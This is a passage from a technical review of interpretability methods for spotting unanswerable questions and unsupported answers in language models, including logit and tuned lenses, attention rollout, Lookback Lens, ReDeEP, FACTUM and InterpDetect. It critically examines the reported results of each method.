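5. Add up the gains of all layers.

Here is an example with four layers:

| Layer | Bits without context | Bits with context | Gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

LI is 0 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. At the last layer, which produces the model's actual prediction, the context saves only 1 bit per token.

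### What the sum counts

If each gain is a bar one layer wide, LI is the area under the layer profile. A gain that appears early and persists therefore counts once for every layer it survives. Write $d_l$ for the change in the gain from layer $l-1$ to layer $l$, starting from zero. For a model with $L$ layers,

$$\mathrm{LI} = \sum_{l=1}^{L} (L-l+1)\,d_l$$

In the example, the changes are 0, 1, 1 and −1 and their weights are 4, 3, 2 and 1, so their weighted sum is again 4. In a 32-layer model, a bit that appears at the first layer and stays adds 32 to LI, while a bit that appears at the last layer adds 1. A context that saves 0.1 bits at every layer has an LI of 3.2, which is higher than that of a context that saves 3 bits at the last layer and none at earlier layers.

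LI therefore depends on both how much the context helps and how early that help becomes readable. Adding up the information that the model gains and loses between layers would instead give 0 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, which is just the gain at the last layer, although Kim and colleagues describe LI as tracking those gains and losses.

The practical reason for using every layer is that the signal at individual layers was unstable, although layer 6 alone already separated answerable from unanswerable questions well in the tests. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) reports a similar problem with finding the intermediate answer in two-step questions, because the layer where it was strongest varied between questions and models. That study counted the intermediate answer as present if any layer ranked it in the top 100. Both results are good reasons to look at more than one layer, but they aren't evidence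 that an equally weighted sum works better than a maximum or weights fitted to labelled data.

### Detecting unanswerable questions

Kim and colleagues tested LI on CoQA and QuAC, which contain conversational questions about a passage, and on CondaQA, which tests understanding of negation. They used equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. The models were versions of Llama 3 and Phi-3 with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters, and the main results come from the smallest model.

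LI had a higher AUROC than the other methods on all three datasets, though the paper shows these results only in charts. The other methods included output entropy and semantic entropy, which measures how much the meanings of several sampled answers differ. Semantic entropy did poorly, perhaps because a model can give the same invented answer every time.

A different limitation of LI is that it scores the question without using the answer, so its value is the same if a model answers a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. It might help identify risky questions before the model writes anything, but it can't show whether a particular answer came from the document.

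It may also respond mainly to shared vocabulary. One passage is about a fish named Asta, and one question about it is "What was the name of the fish?" The passage makes the word "fish" easier to predict, and would do so even if it never named the fish. Unanswerable questions may share fewer words with their passages on average, so a fair test would match answerable and unanswerable questions for word overlap.

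### Sensitivity to the prompt

In the fish story, LI depended heavily on the instruction. When the prompt included "Is this answerable?", LI was 0.2 for the question about the fish's name and −0.4 for "Were they excited?", which the story doesn't answer. With an instruction to answer or say "dont know", the scores were −0.7 and −1.4, and with no instruction they were −6.8 and −7.7. The answerable question scored higher each time, but no single threshold works for all three prompts. A threshold high enough to flag "Were they excited?" with the first prompt would also flag the question about the name with the other two, even though the model correctly answered "Asta" both times.

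Averages over 100 QuAC examples show the same problem:

| Added instruction | Answerable | Unanswerable | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Always answer YES. | 0.329 | 0.295 | 0.033 |
| Is this question answerable? | 0.322 | 0.321 | 0.001 |
| Can you give the correct answer? | 0.180 | 0.117 | 0.064 |
| Did your family like cappuccino? | 0.180 | 0.155 | 0.025 |
| Do you like your answer? | 0.161 | −0.023 | 0.184 |
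| Is this question interesting? | 0.031 | −0.008 | 0.039 |

When the instruction asks directly about answerability, the two groups differ by only 0.001. Unless the scores have an unusual distribution, that corresponds to an AUROC close to 0.5. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that LI separates the groups clearly with and without such an instruction, although the 100 examples may be unrepresentative.

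Without any instruction, LI on QuAC averaged between −4 and −5. Adding an instruction raised it to about 0.32. The irrelevant question about cappuccino raised the score on answerable questions to 0.18, about 97% of the same rise, so the clearer prompt, which Kim and colleagues credit for the rise, can explain very little of it.

Kim and colleagues score the instruction together with the question, which is probably part of the explanation. QuAC questions average only 6.5 tokens, so a short instruction makes up about half of the scored text. If the context had no effect on the instruction's tokens, adding them would halve the score to between −2 and −2.5. The observed scores are above zero, so the instruction must also change the gains themselves.

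With the instruction "Are you certain about the answer?", LI was instead high when the model responded correctly. It averaged 0.467 for answerable questions that the model got right and 0.509, the highest of any group, for unanswerable ones where it correctly declined to answer. The two groups of wrong answers averaged 0.019 and −0.058. Separating correct responses from wrong ones might be more useful than detecting unanswerability, but the results again come from 100 examples, or 20 per group if the five groups were equal in size.

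### Comparison with a single-layer probe

Kim and colleagues also tried LI on a second task, using questions from SQuAD and Natural Questions (NQ), and compared it with probes trained on a single layer. These are the accuracies without an added instruction:

| Method | SQuAD | NQ |
|---|---:|---:|
| LI, all layers | 74.78% | 55.93% |
| Probe, last layer | 51.78% | 55.23% |
| Probe, first layer | 26.14% | 17.04% |

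They conclude that combining all layers gives a stronger signal than any one layer. But 26% accuracy on a two-class task is far below chance, and reversing the probe's decisions would raise its accuracy to 73.86% on SQuAD and 82.96% on NQ. It would then nearly match LI on SQuAD and beat it by 27 percentage points on NQ.

There are two likely explanations, and both undermine the comparison. If the classes are balanced, the first layer carries a strong signal and the probe's labels are reversed, perhaps because of a coding error. If the classes are unbalanced, the probe may be giving nearly every question the rarer label, in which case always choosing the more common label would score about 74% on SQuAD and 83% on NQ without using the model. Nobody should choose a probe's direction from the test results, but scores this far below chance need an explanation before they can serve as a baseline.

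A single layer may be enough for this kind of task. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (Lavi, Milo and Geva, 2025) looks for one direction in a model's hidden states that corresponds to unanswerability. The method adds candidate directions to the hidden states while the model runs and selects one based on how the addition changes the model's tendency to decline to answer. A new question's unanswerability score is the projection of its hidden state onto that direction. In tests on two open models and four datasets, the method transferred to new datasets better than prompting or trained classifiers did.

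### Calibration and cost

LI isn't a probability, so Kim and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to convert it into one. They used QuAC to measure the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the predicted probability and how often the prediction was right. They compared LI with a score based on the model's output probabilities. With 100 labelled examples for the fit, LI had an error of 0.187 without an instruction and 0.177 with the answerability instruction, compared with 0.398 and 0.276 for the output score. With only 10 examples, LI's error was lower without the instruction (0.365 against 0.451) but higher with it (0.343 against 0.312).

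LI's calibration comes from the regression, which needs labelled examples, although Kim and colleagues call LI inherently better calibrated. A calibration error of 0.177 is also large. If the test kept the equal split between answerable and unanswerable questions, assigning every question a probability of 0.5 would give an error of zero without distinguishing the two kinds. In another test, the error was as low as 0.039, but the task was to detect whether the prompt contained an instruction, which an operator already knows.

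The second run adds little compute because it contains only the question. Kim and colleagues report a total of 1.01 forward passes for QuAC, 1.02 for CoQA and 1.16 for CondaQA, which has shorter passages and longer questions. They report about 100 for semantic entropy.

These figures leave out the logit lens, which has to score the whole vocabulary at every layer. Llama 3 8B has about 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, so scoring the vocabulary once takes about half a billion multiplications. The model normally does this only at the last layer, and doing it at the other 31 takes roughly twice as much computation as running the model on the same token. Only the question's tokens need the logit lens, so the total would still be about 1.1 forward passes on QuAC but would rise to about 1.8 on CondaQA.

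### Why the logit lens misreads early layers

In the fish example without an instruction, LI was −6.8 even though the context made the question 1.2 bits easier for the model to predict at its last layer. The earlier layers must therefore have contributed a total of −8.0, because the story made the question harder to predict when the lens was applied to them. True usable information could not be negative on average, as LI is on QuAC, because the best available predictor would ignore context that made its predictions worse. The lens cannot ignore the context, because it applies the same output step whatever the layer contains.

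*LLM Microscope* (2025) says the mismatch occurs at earlier layers because ordinary training applies that step only to the final hidden states. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of layer 2, whose hidden state may mostly hold positional information in a direction that the output matrix doesn't pick up.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, measured the logit lens's errors by comparing its average prediction over many positions with the model's average final prediction. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the average final predictions of two Pythia models, one 75 times the size of the other, differed by only 0.0068 bits. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the logit lens's top prediction at more than half the layers was often the word the model had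 just read. Such predictions reveal very little about whether the context helps to predict the next word.

The lens can be inaccurate for three reasons. It leaves out whatever the remaining layers would add, and those additions may be far from zero on average. A few dimensions of the hidden state can also have extremely large values at some layers and not at others. Finally, the way the model encodes information changes with depth, often sharply at the last layer.

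Taking the difference between two runs removes an error only if the error is the same size in both. Taking logarithms can then magnify any error that remains. If the lens gives a question token a probability of 0.95 in a million without the context and 0.67 in a million with it, that layer contributes −0.5 bits for the token, the same as if the probability in the model's actual prediction had fallen from 0.71 to 0.5. This also weakens Kim and colleagues' conclusion that models create and lose usable information from layer to layer, because some of the measured rises and falls may come from the lens.

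One way to limit the damage is to leave out the early layers. *LayerLens* (Rathi, 2026) excluded layers below 10 from the summary statistics for Qwen3-0.6B, a 28-layer model. Its uncertainty score, based on how a token's rank changes across layers, predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.815, compared with 0.778 for the final probability. However, the score uses the rank of the correct next token, which isn't known while a model is in use. LI avoids this particular problem because the question is already in the prompt.

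### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' solution is to train a small correction for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l)$$

The vector $b_l$ approximates what the later layers add on average, and the matrix $A_l$ converts the layer's encoding into the one the output step needs. Training adjusts only $A_l$ and $b_l$ to bring the lens's prediction as close as possible to the model's final prediction. Training doesn't use the correct answers, so it doesn't reward the lens for learning facts that the model hasn't learned.

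In tests on models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted text better. A lens trained on one model also worked on fine-tuned versions of that model. On Vicuna 13B, a chat model derived from LLaMA 13B, a lens trained on LLaMA worked almost as well as one trained on Vicuna itself. The original training procedure takes 250 steps and about 65 million tokens. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* used it on three newer models of 8 to 9 billion parameters.

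Replacing the logit lens with a tuned lens would probably make LI less noisy, but LI would still score the question and count early gains repeatedly. The tuned lens may also hide intermediate steps, because training rewards it for predicting the model's final answer as early as it can. Given the prompt "The capital of the country where Mount Kilimanjaro stands is", the model may first work out "Tanzania" and then "Dodoma", and the tuned lens may hide "Tanzania". Similarly, if "Peru" from a document became readable in the middle layers before the model settled on "Tanzania", the tuned lens might show less of "Peru" than the logit lens would.

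The correction can also fail on unfamiliar kinds of input. *LatentLens* (2026) tested the tuned lens on the hidden states of image patches in four models that take both images and text as input. It made slightly more patches interpretable in one model and fewer in the other three. In one of those three, it helped at early layers, but the share of interpretable patches fell by 31 to 44 percentage points at layers 24 to 31.

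Like a probe, even a better lens mainly shows what someone can decode from a hidden state, as Barez, Wu and colleagues note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research. To find out whether later layers depend on that information, researchers have to change the hidden state and see what happens to the output.

### Other ways to read the middle layers

InfoRidge, the method in *The Generalization Ridge* (Chang, Deng and Chen, 2025), estimates the mutual information between the hidden state at the last position and the correct next token, without using the output step. For a batch of examples, it measures how similar each pair of hidden states is and how similar each pair of target tokens is. The estimate is high when the two sets of similarities match. Because InfoRidge has no comparison run, it measures information about the answer from any source, including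 memory.

In models from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B, the estimate rose through the early layers, peaked before the end and then fell. For example, Chang and colleagues trained a 12-layer GPT-2 to continue number sequences. They then took its prediction after each layer and tested it on sequences like those in training and on sequences built with a different rule:

| Layer | Estimated information | Accuracy, familiar sequences | Accuracy, unfamiliar sequences |
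|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 | 0.188 | 0.2% | 35.4% |
| 10 | 0.272 | 53.4% | 56.9% |
| 11 | 0.248 | 79.2% | 52.7% |
| 12 | 0.019 | 93.2% | 50.0% |

They interpret the peak as the point where the model holds the information that generalises best, and the fall as a shift towards memorised patterns. The drop in accuracy on unfamiliar sequences fits this interpretation, but it is only 7 percentage points.

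The estimate can't be an amount of information in the usual sense. The familiar sequences have 13 possible answers, which makes 3.7 bits if all are equally likely. Fano's inequality implies that a model that chooses correctly 93% of the time must have at least 3.1 of those bits in its final hidden state, more than a hundred times the estimate of 0.019.

The way InfoRidge measures similarity may explain the gap. If all the final hidden states point in nearly the same direction, every pair looks alike and the estimate approaches zero, even if the small remaining differences determine the answer. Chang and colleagues found the same trend with two other similarity formulas, but those formulas could have the same weakness.

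Their better evidence comes from an experiment in which they froze the model's weights and trained only one multiplier per layer, which controls how much that layer adds to the residual stream. Training on unfamiliar data gave the last layers smaller multipliers than training on familiar data did. For Llama 3.1 8B on a set of commonsense questions, training on unfamiliar data also raised accuracy on that data from zero to 21.1%. These results support the view that middle and late layers do different work, and they don't rely on a lens or an estimate of information.

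Another readout, the Jacobian lens, measures what a hidden state tends to make the model write. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes it with the formulas

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right], \qquad p_l = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_l h_l))$$

The derivative measures how a small change to the hidden state at position $t$ and layer $l$ affects the final hidden state at the same position or a later one, $t'$. The matrix is the average of this derivative over many positions in 1,000 prompts. The tuned lens learns its correction by imitating the model's next prediction, but this matrix comes from the model's response to small changes and also covers words that the model might write later.

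When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to count to five and "introspect deeply", its middle layers showed words such as "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply. Only the last few layers switched to the next word of the output. In a reply that begins "According to the document", the Jacobian lens might therefore show "Peru" at a middle layer several tokens before the model writes it.

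The Jacobian lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token. It also couldn't simply replace the logit lens in LI, which needs the probability of the next token. A word can rank highly in the Jacobian lens because the model may write it much later.

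## Scoring attention heads and feed-forward blocks separately

The logit lens can show that an answer has become readable at some layer, but not whether the attention heads or the feed-forward block made it readable. Several methods therefore score the two separately, and they need only one run of the model, with the document in its input.

### The share of attention on the document

At each position, an attention head gives a weight to every token up to that point, and the weights add up to 1. The simplest measure of context use is the total weight on the document's tokens, averaged over the heads in a layer. If the heads in layer 20 give the document 60% of their weight just before the model writes "Peru", that layer scores 0.6.

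But a token's weight is only part of what determines its contribution. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write a head's output at position $i$ as

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j)$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight on token $j$ and $f(x_j)$ is the vector the head computes from that token's hidden state. A large weight on a short vector adds almost nothing. Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its weight to a full stop whose vector has length 0.1, and 0.1 to "Peru", whose vector has length 3. The full stop adds a vector of length 0.09 and "Peru" adds one of length 0.3, so "Peru" contributes over three times as much with a ninth of the weight.

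Kobayashi and colleagues proposed measuring the length of $\alpha f(x)$ instead, and tested this on BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions. Earlier work had found that BERT's heads put large weights on the marker that separates two paragraphs, although changing those weights did not affect the model's predictions. The vector lengths explain this, because the heads tended to give the separator the most weight where its vector was short. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for the separator, but only −0.06 for ordinary words. Since the weights must add up to 1, a head with nothing useful to copy must still give weight to some part of the input.

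Generative models often give a lot of weight to the first token of the prompt, which *FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) calls an attention sink. The attention share can therefore change a lot depending on whether that token counts as part of the context.

### Tracing attention back through the layers

By the upper layers, the hidden state at each position holds information from many tokens. A head that attends to the question may therefore be picking up a word that an earlier head copied there from the document. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, developed attention rollout to trace such routes. They average the heads' weights in each layer into a matrix $W_l$, mix it with the identity matrix $I$ to represent what each position keeps in its residual stream, and multiply the layers together:

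$$A_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = A_L \cdots A_2 A_1$$

Suppose that in layer 1, the word "country" in the question puts 0.6 of its attention on "Peru", and in layer 2, the answer position puts 0.8 of its attention on "country". In both layers, the rest of each position's attention goes to itself. The answer position's raw attention to "Peru" is therefore zero in both layers. Rollout halves the two weights to 0.3 and 0.4, then multiplies them to give "Peru" a score of 0.12.

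For their main test, Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer model to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They then replaced each input word with a placeholder to measure how much it mattered. In the top layer, rollout's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.71 with this measure, compared with 0.29 for raw attention. On a sentiment classifier, they used a gradient-based measure of importance instead, and neither method's correlation with it exceeded 0.13.

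Each position in that six-layer model could attend to text on both sides, but in a generative model each position attends only to earlier ones. The first tokens in the prompt therefore receive more attention, and Abnar and Zuidema warned that this would bias rollout towards them without a correction. *AtMan* (2023) tested how well rollout on a generative model located the relevant text in SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. Rollout reached a mean average precision of 23.1, against 73.7 for the paper's own method, which changes the attention to parts of the input and measures the effect on the output. The developers of the competing method made this comparison, but the difference is large.

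Rollout also treats attention weight as contribution and assumes every position keeps half of its old content. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) replaced the fixed half with measured vector lengths and got different results. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (2023) extended the approach to feed-forward blocks, which rollout leaves out. Researchers still use rollout, but *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) makes clear that rollout's results describe the routes attention provides, not how the hidden states change.

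### Lookback Lens

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, kept raw attention weights but let a classifier work out which heads matter. For each head, they compare the average weight per context token, $\bar{a}_{\mathrm{context}}$, with the average weight per token the model has already written, $\bar{a}_{\mathrm{new}}$:

$$\mathrm{LR} = \frac{\bar{a}_{\mathrm{context}}}{\bar{a}_{\mathrm{context}} + \bar{a}_{\mathrm{new}}}$$

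Averaging reduces the effect of length. If 200 context tokens share 0.8 of the weight and 20 answer tokens share 0.2, the averages are 0.004 and 0.01, so the lookback ratio is 0.29 even though the context has most of the weight. A head that spreads its attention evenly scores 0.5 whatever the lengths. At the first answer token, the model hasn't written anything yet, so *LEMON* (2026), a more recent monitor based on attention maps, sets $\bar{a}_{\mathrm{new}}$ to zero, which makes the ratio 1 for every head.

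Llama-2-7B-Chat has 32 layers of 32 heads, so each token has 1,024 ratios. Chuang and colleagues averaged each ratio over a passage and trained a logistic regression to predict whether the passage was supported. GPT-4o labelled the training data, which came from news summaries and answers to questions. The table shows AUROCs when the training and test tasks differ, and includes a classifier trained on the hidden states of layer 28 for comparison.

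| Training task → test task | Passages tested | Lookback Lens | Hidden states |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Questions → summaries | Marked in advance | 0.853 | 0.836 |
| Summaries → questions | Marked in advance | 0.820 | 0.847 |
| Questions → summaries | Windows of 8 tokens | 0.661 | 0.577 |
| Summaries → questions | Windows of 8 tokens | 0.660 | 0.588 |

The paper describes Lookback Lens as consistently better on new tasks, but the second row is an exception. The last two rows are closer to real use because nobody marks the suspicious passages in advance. In those rows, Lookback Lens is clearly better than the hidden-state classifier but not very accurate. The hidden-state classifier did better on the task it was trained on, scoring 0.952 to 0.973 with 8-token windows against 0.853 to 0.871 for Lookback Lens, so much of what it learned must have been specific to that task.

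The regression also showed that a higher ratio, meaning more attention to the context, went with supported text for some heads and unsupported text for others. Chuang and colleagues suggest that heads of the second kind keep the answer consistent with itself. When trained on questions and tested on summaries, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.754 with the 100 heads that had the most positive coefficients, 0.744 with the 100 that had the most negative, and 0.828 with the 100 that had the largest coefficients in magnitude. Averaging attention over all the heads in a layer would therefore discard useful information.

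Layers 13–20 were the most informative. Layers 13–16 and layers 17–20 each reached about 0.81 on their own, compared with 0.70 for the first four layers and 0.66 for the last four.

Applying the classifier to another model is harder because the two models' heads don't correspond. Chuang and colleagues ran a 13B model on the 7B model's answers and fitted a linear map from its 1,600 heads to the 7B model's 1,024. With this map, the classifier trained on the 7B model scored 0.735 and 0.782 on the two new-task tests with marked passages, compared with 0.840 and 0.843 for one trained on the 13B model.

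### ReDeEP's external context score

Lookback Lens measures which text the attention heads attend to, but not whether the answer resembles that text, and it leaves out the feed-forward blocks. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) gives each head an external context score and each feed-forward block a parametric knowledge score.

To compute the external score, they take the 10% of document tokens to which a head gives the most attention and average their hidden states. The score is the cosine similarity between that average and the hidden state of the current answer token:

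$$E_n^{l,h} = \cos\left(\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S} h_L(j),\; h_L(n)\right)$$

$S$ is the set of tokens that head $h$ in layer $l$ selects, $n$ is the position of the answer token, and $h_L(j)$ is the hidden state at position $j$ after the last layer. The score for an answer is the average of its tokens' scores.

The external score uses hidden states from the last layer, whichever layer the head is in. Suppose the answer token's final hidden state is (1, 0), and two document tokens have final hidden states (1, 0) and (0, 1). A head that selects only the first document token scores 1, and a head that selects both scores 0.71. Both scores would be the same whether the head was in layer 3 or layer 30. The external score can therefore rank heads by how well the tokens they select match the answer, but it doesn't measure what a head adds to the residual stream, so plotting it against layer number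 would not show the document's influence accumulating.

A high score also doesn't show that the model used the document, because an answer recalled from memory can resemble a correct document just as closely. The external score is better described as agreement between the answer and the text a head attends to.

### ReDeEP's parametric knowledge score

The second score applies the logit lens just before and just after a feed-forward block. Sun and colleagues measure the change in the prediction by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each prediction with the average of the two:

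$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\sum_i P_i\log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac12\sum_i Q_i\log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}, \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$$

Say the lens gives "Peru" and "Tanzania" probabilities of (0.5, 0.5) before the block and (0.9, 0.1) after it. The average of the two distributions is (0.7, 0.3). The first sum is $0.5\log_2(0.5/0.7) + 0.5\log_2(0.5/0.3) = 0.126$ and the second is $0.9\log_2(0.9/0.7) + 0.1\log_2(0.1/0.3) = 0.168$. The average of the two sums is about 0.147 bits.

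The score would also have been 0.147 if the block had moved the prediction to (0.1, 0.9), because it is the same whether the block favours the answer from the document or the one from memory. Sun and colleagues treat any change as added parametric knowledge because they believe the model stores facts in its feed-forward blocks. But a block might instead be processing something that a head has just copied from the document. The score also depends on the plain logit lens, which is unreliable at early layers.

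### What the scores looked like in Llama2-7B

Sun and colleagues computed both scores for Llama2-7B on the training part of RAGTruth. The external score was higher on average for truthful answers in 1,006 of the model's 1,024 heads. The heads' scores are not independent, however, because they all use the same final hidden states. If truthful answers are generally closer to their documents, nearly every head will show a difference, even one that has no effect on the answer. A later comparison with simpler signals shows that task type also explains much of ReDeEP's score.

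The heads with the largest differences were often copying heads. When such a head attends to "Peru", it raises the score of "Peru" as the next word. Elhage and colleagues identified copying heads by the share of positive eigenvalues in a matrix that describes how attending to each word changes the score of every possible next word. Computing those eigenvalues is slow for a large model, so Sun and colleagues estimate the share from the matrix's trace (the sum of its diagonal) and from bounds on where the eigenvalues can lie.

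Across heads, this copying score had a correlation of 0.41 with the difference in external score between truthful and hallucinated responses, and 0.46 with how closely a head's external score followed the labels. Copying therefore accounts for about a fifth of the variation between heads. The correlations may be limited partly by how the copying score is calculated. The paper describes ranking heads by the absolute value of the trace, so a head that strongly lowers the score of the words it attends to could rank as a copying head.

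The parametric knowledge score was higher for hallucinated answers, especially in later layers. Sun and colleagues call the later blocks whose scores correlate most with hallucination "knowledge FFNs" (feed-forward networks). They conclude that these blocks add too much remembered information.

Another comparison used truthful answers to questions that the model could also answer without the document. The parametric score was lower for these than for hallucinated answers. The paper presents this as support, but it casts some doubt on the score as a measure of memory use, because the model can answer these questions from memory. Perhaps the feed-forward blocks change the prediction less when the model settles on its answer early. A better test would compare truthful answers that the model could give without the document with truthful answers that it couldn't, since both groups would be correct.

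Sun and colleagues also tested whether the heads were attending to the wrong text. For each hallucinated passage, GPT-4o judged whether the part of the document that received the most attention was relevant to the error, and in 77.5% of cases it was. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model usually attends to the right text but then loses the information. That would fit the earlier evidence that models can encode a fact without using it. However, they report no comparable figure for truthful answers or for randomly chosen parts of the document, so some of the 77.5% could be chance.

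### Interventions on heads and blocks

To test whether copying heads and feed-forward blocks affect the answer, which correlations can't show, Sun and colleagues changed them and measured how much less likely the model became to produce truthful answers. They replaced the attention patterns of the top 32 copying heads with random noise and, for comparison, did the same to the nearest other heads in the same layers. They also multiplied the output of the top five knowledge feed-forward blocks by ten, using blocks in adjacent layers as the comparison. In both experiments, changing the selected components had a much larger effect than changing the others.

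The result for heads is fairly good evidence that copying heads help the model write truthful answers. The feed-forward result is harder to interpret, because the damage might have nothing to do with remembered facts. The chosen blocks had high parametric scores, which means they already changed the prediction a lot, so multiplying their output by ten should change it even more. It also pushes the hidden state far from its usual values.

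A second intervention makes smaller changes, meant to improve the answers. When the detector's score for a token passes a threshold, the intervention strengthens the copying heads (by a factor of 5 on RAGTruth) and weakens the knowledge FFNs (by a factor of 0.2). In pairwise comparisons, GPT-4o rated the resulting answers somewhat more truthful. This supports the idea that the balance between heads and FFNs matters, but because the intervention changes both at once, the result doesn't show which change helped.

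### How well ReDeEP detects bad answers

The detector adds up the parametric scores of selected blocks and subtracts the external scores of selected heads, with weights that Sun and colleagues chose using validation data. A faster version uses attention to match each chunk of the answer with a chunk of the document, and a separate embedding model to measure how similar the two chunks are. This version does not use the model's own hidden states to compute the external score.

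The table gives AUROCs on RAGTruth for each score alone and for the full detector.

| Model and version | Parametric only | External only | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama2-7B, tokens | 0.695 | 0.723 | 0.733 |
| Llama2-7B, chunks | 0.618 | 0.710 | 0.746 |
| Llama2-13B, tokens | 0.721 | 0.804 | 0.818 |
| Llama2-13B, chunks | 0.661 | 0.723 | 0.824 |
| Llama3-8B, tokens | 0.610 | 0.734 | 0.752 |
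| Llama3-8B, chunks | 0.608 | 0.692 | 0.729 |

In the token version, adding the parametric score to the external score raises the AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.02. The gain is larger in the chunk version, up to 0.10 for Llama2-13B. On other data, the parametric score can be more useful than the external score. On Dolly, a second set of tasks with accurate documents, the chunk version for Llama3-8B scored 0.733 with the parametric score alone, 0.617 with the external score alone and 0.735 with both.

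The choice of components also varied widely. The token version on RAGTruth used one head and ten feed-forward blocks for Llama2-7B, but three heads and 30 blocks for Llama3-8B. Llama3-8B has 32 layers, so "knowledge FFN" there covers nearly every feed-forward block in the model. Yeh and colleagues cite the need to select heads and layers as a weakness of this approach.

Sun and colleagues report that ReDeEP beats every other method on RAGTruth, but their table lists identical results for Llama2-7B and Llama2-13B, to four decimal places on both datasets, for perplexity, length-normalised entropy and an energy score. Two different models would almost never match this closely, so at least one set is probably a copying error. The table also gives entropy an AUROC of 0.591 on RAGTruth for both models, well below the values that Yeh and colleagues measured, so ReDeEP's advantage over simple uncertainty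 scores is probably smaller than the paper suggests. Its advantage over some trained classifiers is also small. SAPLMA, which uses hidden states directly, scored 0.803 on Llama2-13B in the same table, and *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) describes the two methods as performing equally well on RAGTruth.

### FACTUM: checking citations

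Dassen and colleagues adapted ReDeEP to detect wrong citations in long reports. A model might correctly write that the standard dose is 100 mg but cite a document that gives a different dose.

They object first that ReDeEP's external score is computed over the whole prompt, so attention to the instructions, the question and the attention sink dilutes the signal from the documents. The formula that Sun and colleagues published covers only the retrieved context, so the objection doesn't apply to it, though it may apply to their code. The second objection, that the parametric score relies on the logit lens, is sound.

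FACTUM computes four scores at the digit that identifies the cited source:

- Contextual alignment is the cosine similarity between the digit's final hidden state and an attention-weighted average of the source documents' final hidden states.
- Attention sink usage is the attention a head gives to the first token.
- Parametric force is the length of the vector that a feed-forward block adds to the residual stream.
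- Pathway alignment is the cosine similarity between what the attention heads add in a layer and what the feed-forward block adds.

If the heads add (3, 0) and the feed-forward block adds (0, 4), the force is 4 and the alignment is 0. If the block adds (4, 0) instead, the force is still 4 but the alignment is 1. Both scores are computed directly from what a layer writes to the residual stream, so, unlike ReDeEP's external score, they can be compared across layers. Contextual alignment still uses last-layer hidden states.

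Dassen and colleagues tested this on reports that two Llama models wrote from up to 15 documents. A larger Llama model labelled the citations, and its labels agreed reasonably well with people's on a sample of 100. With logistic regression, FACTUM had an AUROC of 0.715 on the 3B model and 0.737 on the 8B model, compared with 0.668 and 0.536 for their version of ReDeEP's scores. FACTUM's lead on the 8B model was smaller over length-normalised entropy, which reached 0.671 without any training. FACTUM's precision on that model was 0.334, so about two of every three citations it flagged were actually correct.

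Dassen and colleagues found that parametric force was higher for correct citations than for incorrect ones in both models, the opposite of what we would expect if strong feed-forward activity meant that the model was ignoring its documents. They suggest that the model uses its memory to confirm what it has read. But the score is measured on a digit such as "1", and training can't have taught the model which document would be number 1 in this prompt. A simpler explanation is that feed-forward blocks do more than recall facts, and that the force score includes all of this work. The result doesn't directly contradict ReDeEP, because a long vector may not change the prediction much and ReDeEP looked at whole answers.

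The paper also claims that larger models coordinate their components differently. Pathway alignment was higher for correct citations in the 3B model. In the 8B model, it was lower with logistic regression but higher with the other two classifiers. The 8B analysis used only the top 25% of components, whereas the 3B analysis used all of them. A difference between two models that appears with only one classifier is not enough to establish an effect of model size.

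### InterpDetect: a small model as the scorer

*InterpDetect* (Tan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used ReDeEP's scores from Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, to check GPT-4.1 mini's answers to questions about companies' financial reports. It used 476 features, consisting of the chunk version of the external score for 448 attention heads and the parametric score for 28 feed-forward blocks. A classifier learned from labelled examples which combinations of these features indicated an unsupported sentence, and it flagged any answer that contained at least one sentence it had flagged.

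Hallucinated answers again had lower external scores and, in later layers, higher parametric scores. However, Tan and colleagues did not find the earlier correlation with copying heads in Qwen3-0.6B, so they used every head. Copying heads may therefore be a useful guide in Llama models but not in general.

On GPT-4.1 mini's answers, the small model scored an F1 of 75.4%, close to the 76.9% of GPT-5 when prompted to judge them. F1, the paper's main measure, combines precision (the share of flagged answers that are bad) and recall (the share of bad answers flagged). The published percentages imply that 83 answers were bad. The small model flagged 78 of them and raised 46 false alarms, while GPT-5 flagged 55 and raised 5 false alarms. The small model would suit a system in which something else checks each flagged answer, and GPT-5 would suit one that blocks flagged answers outright.

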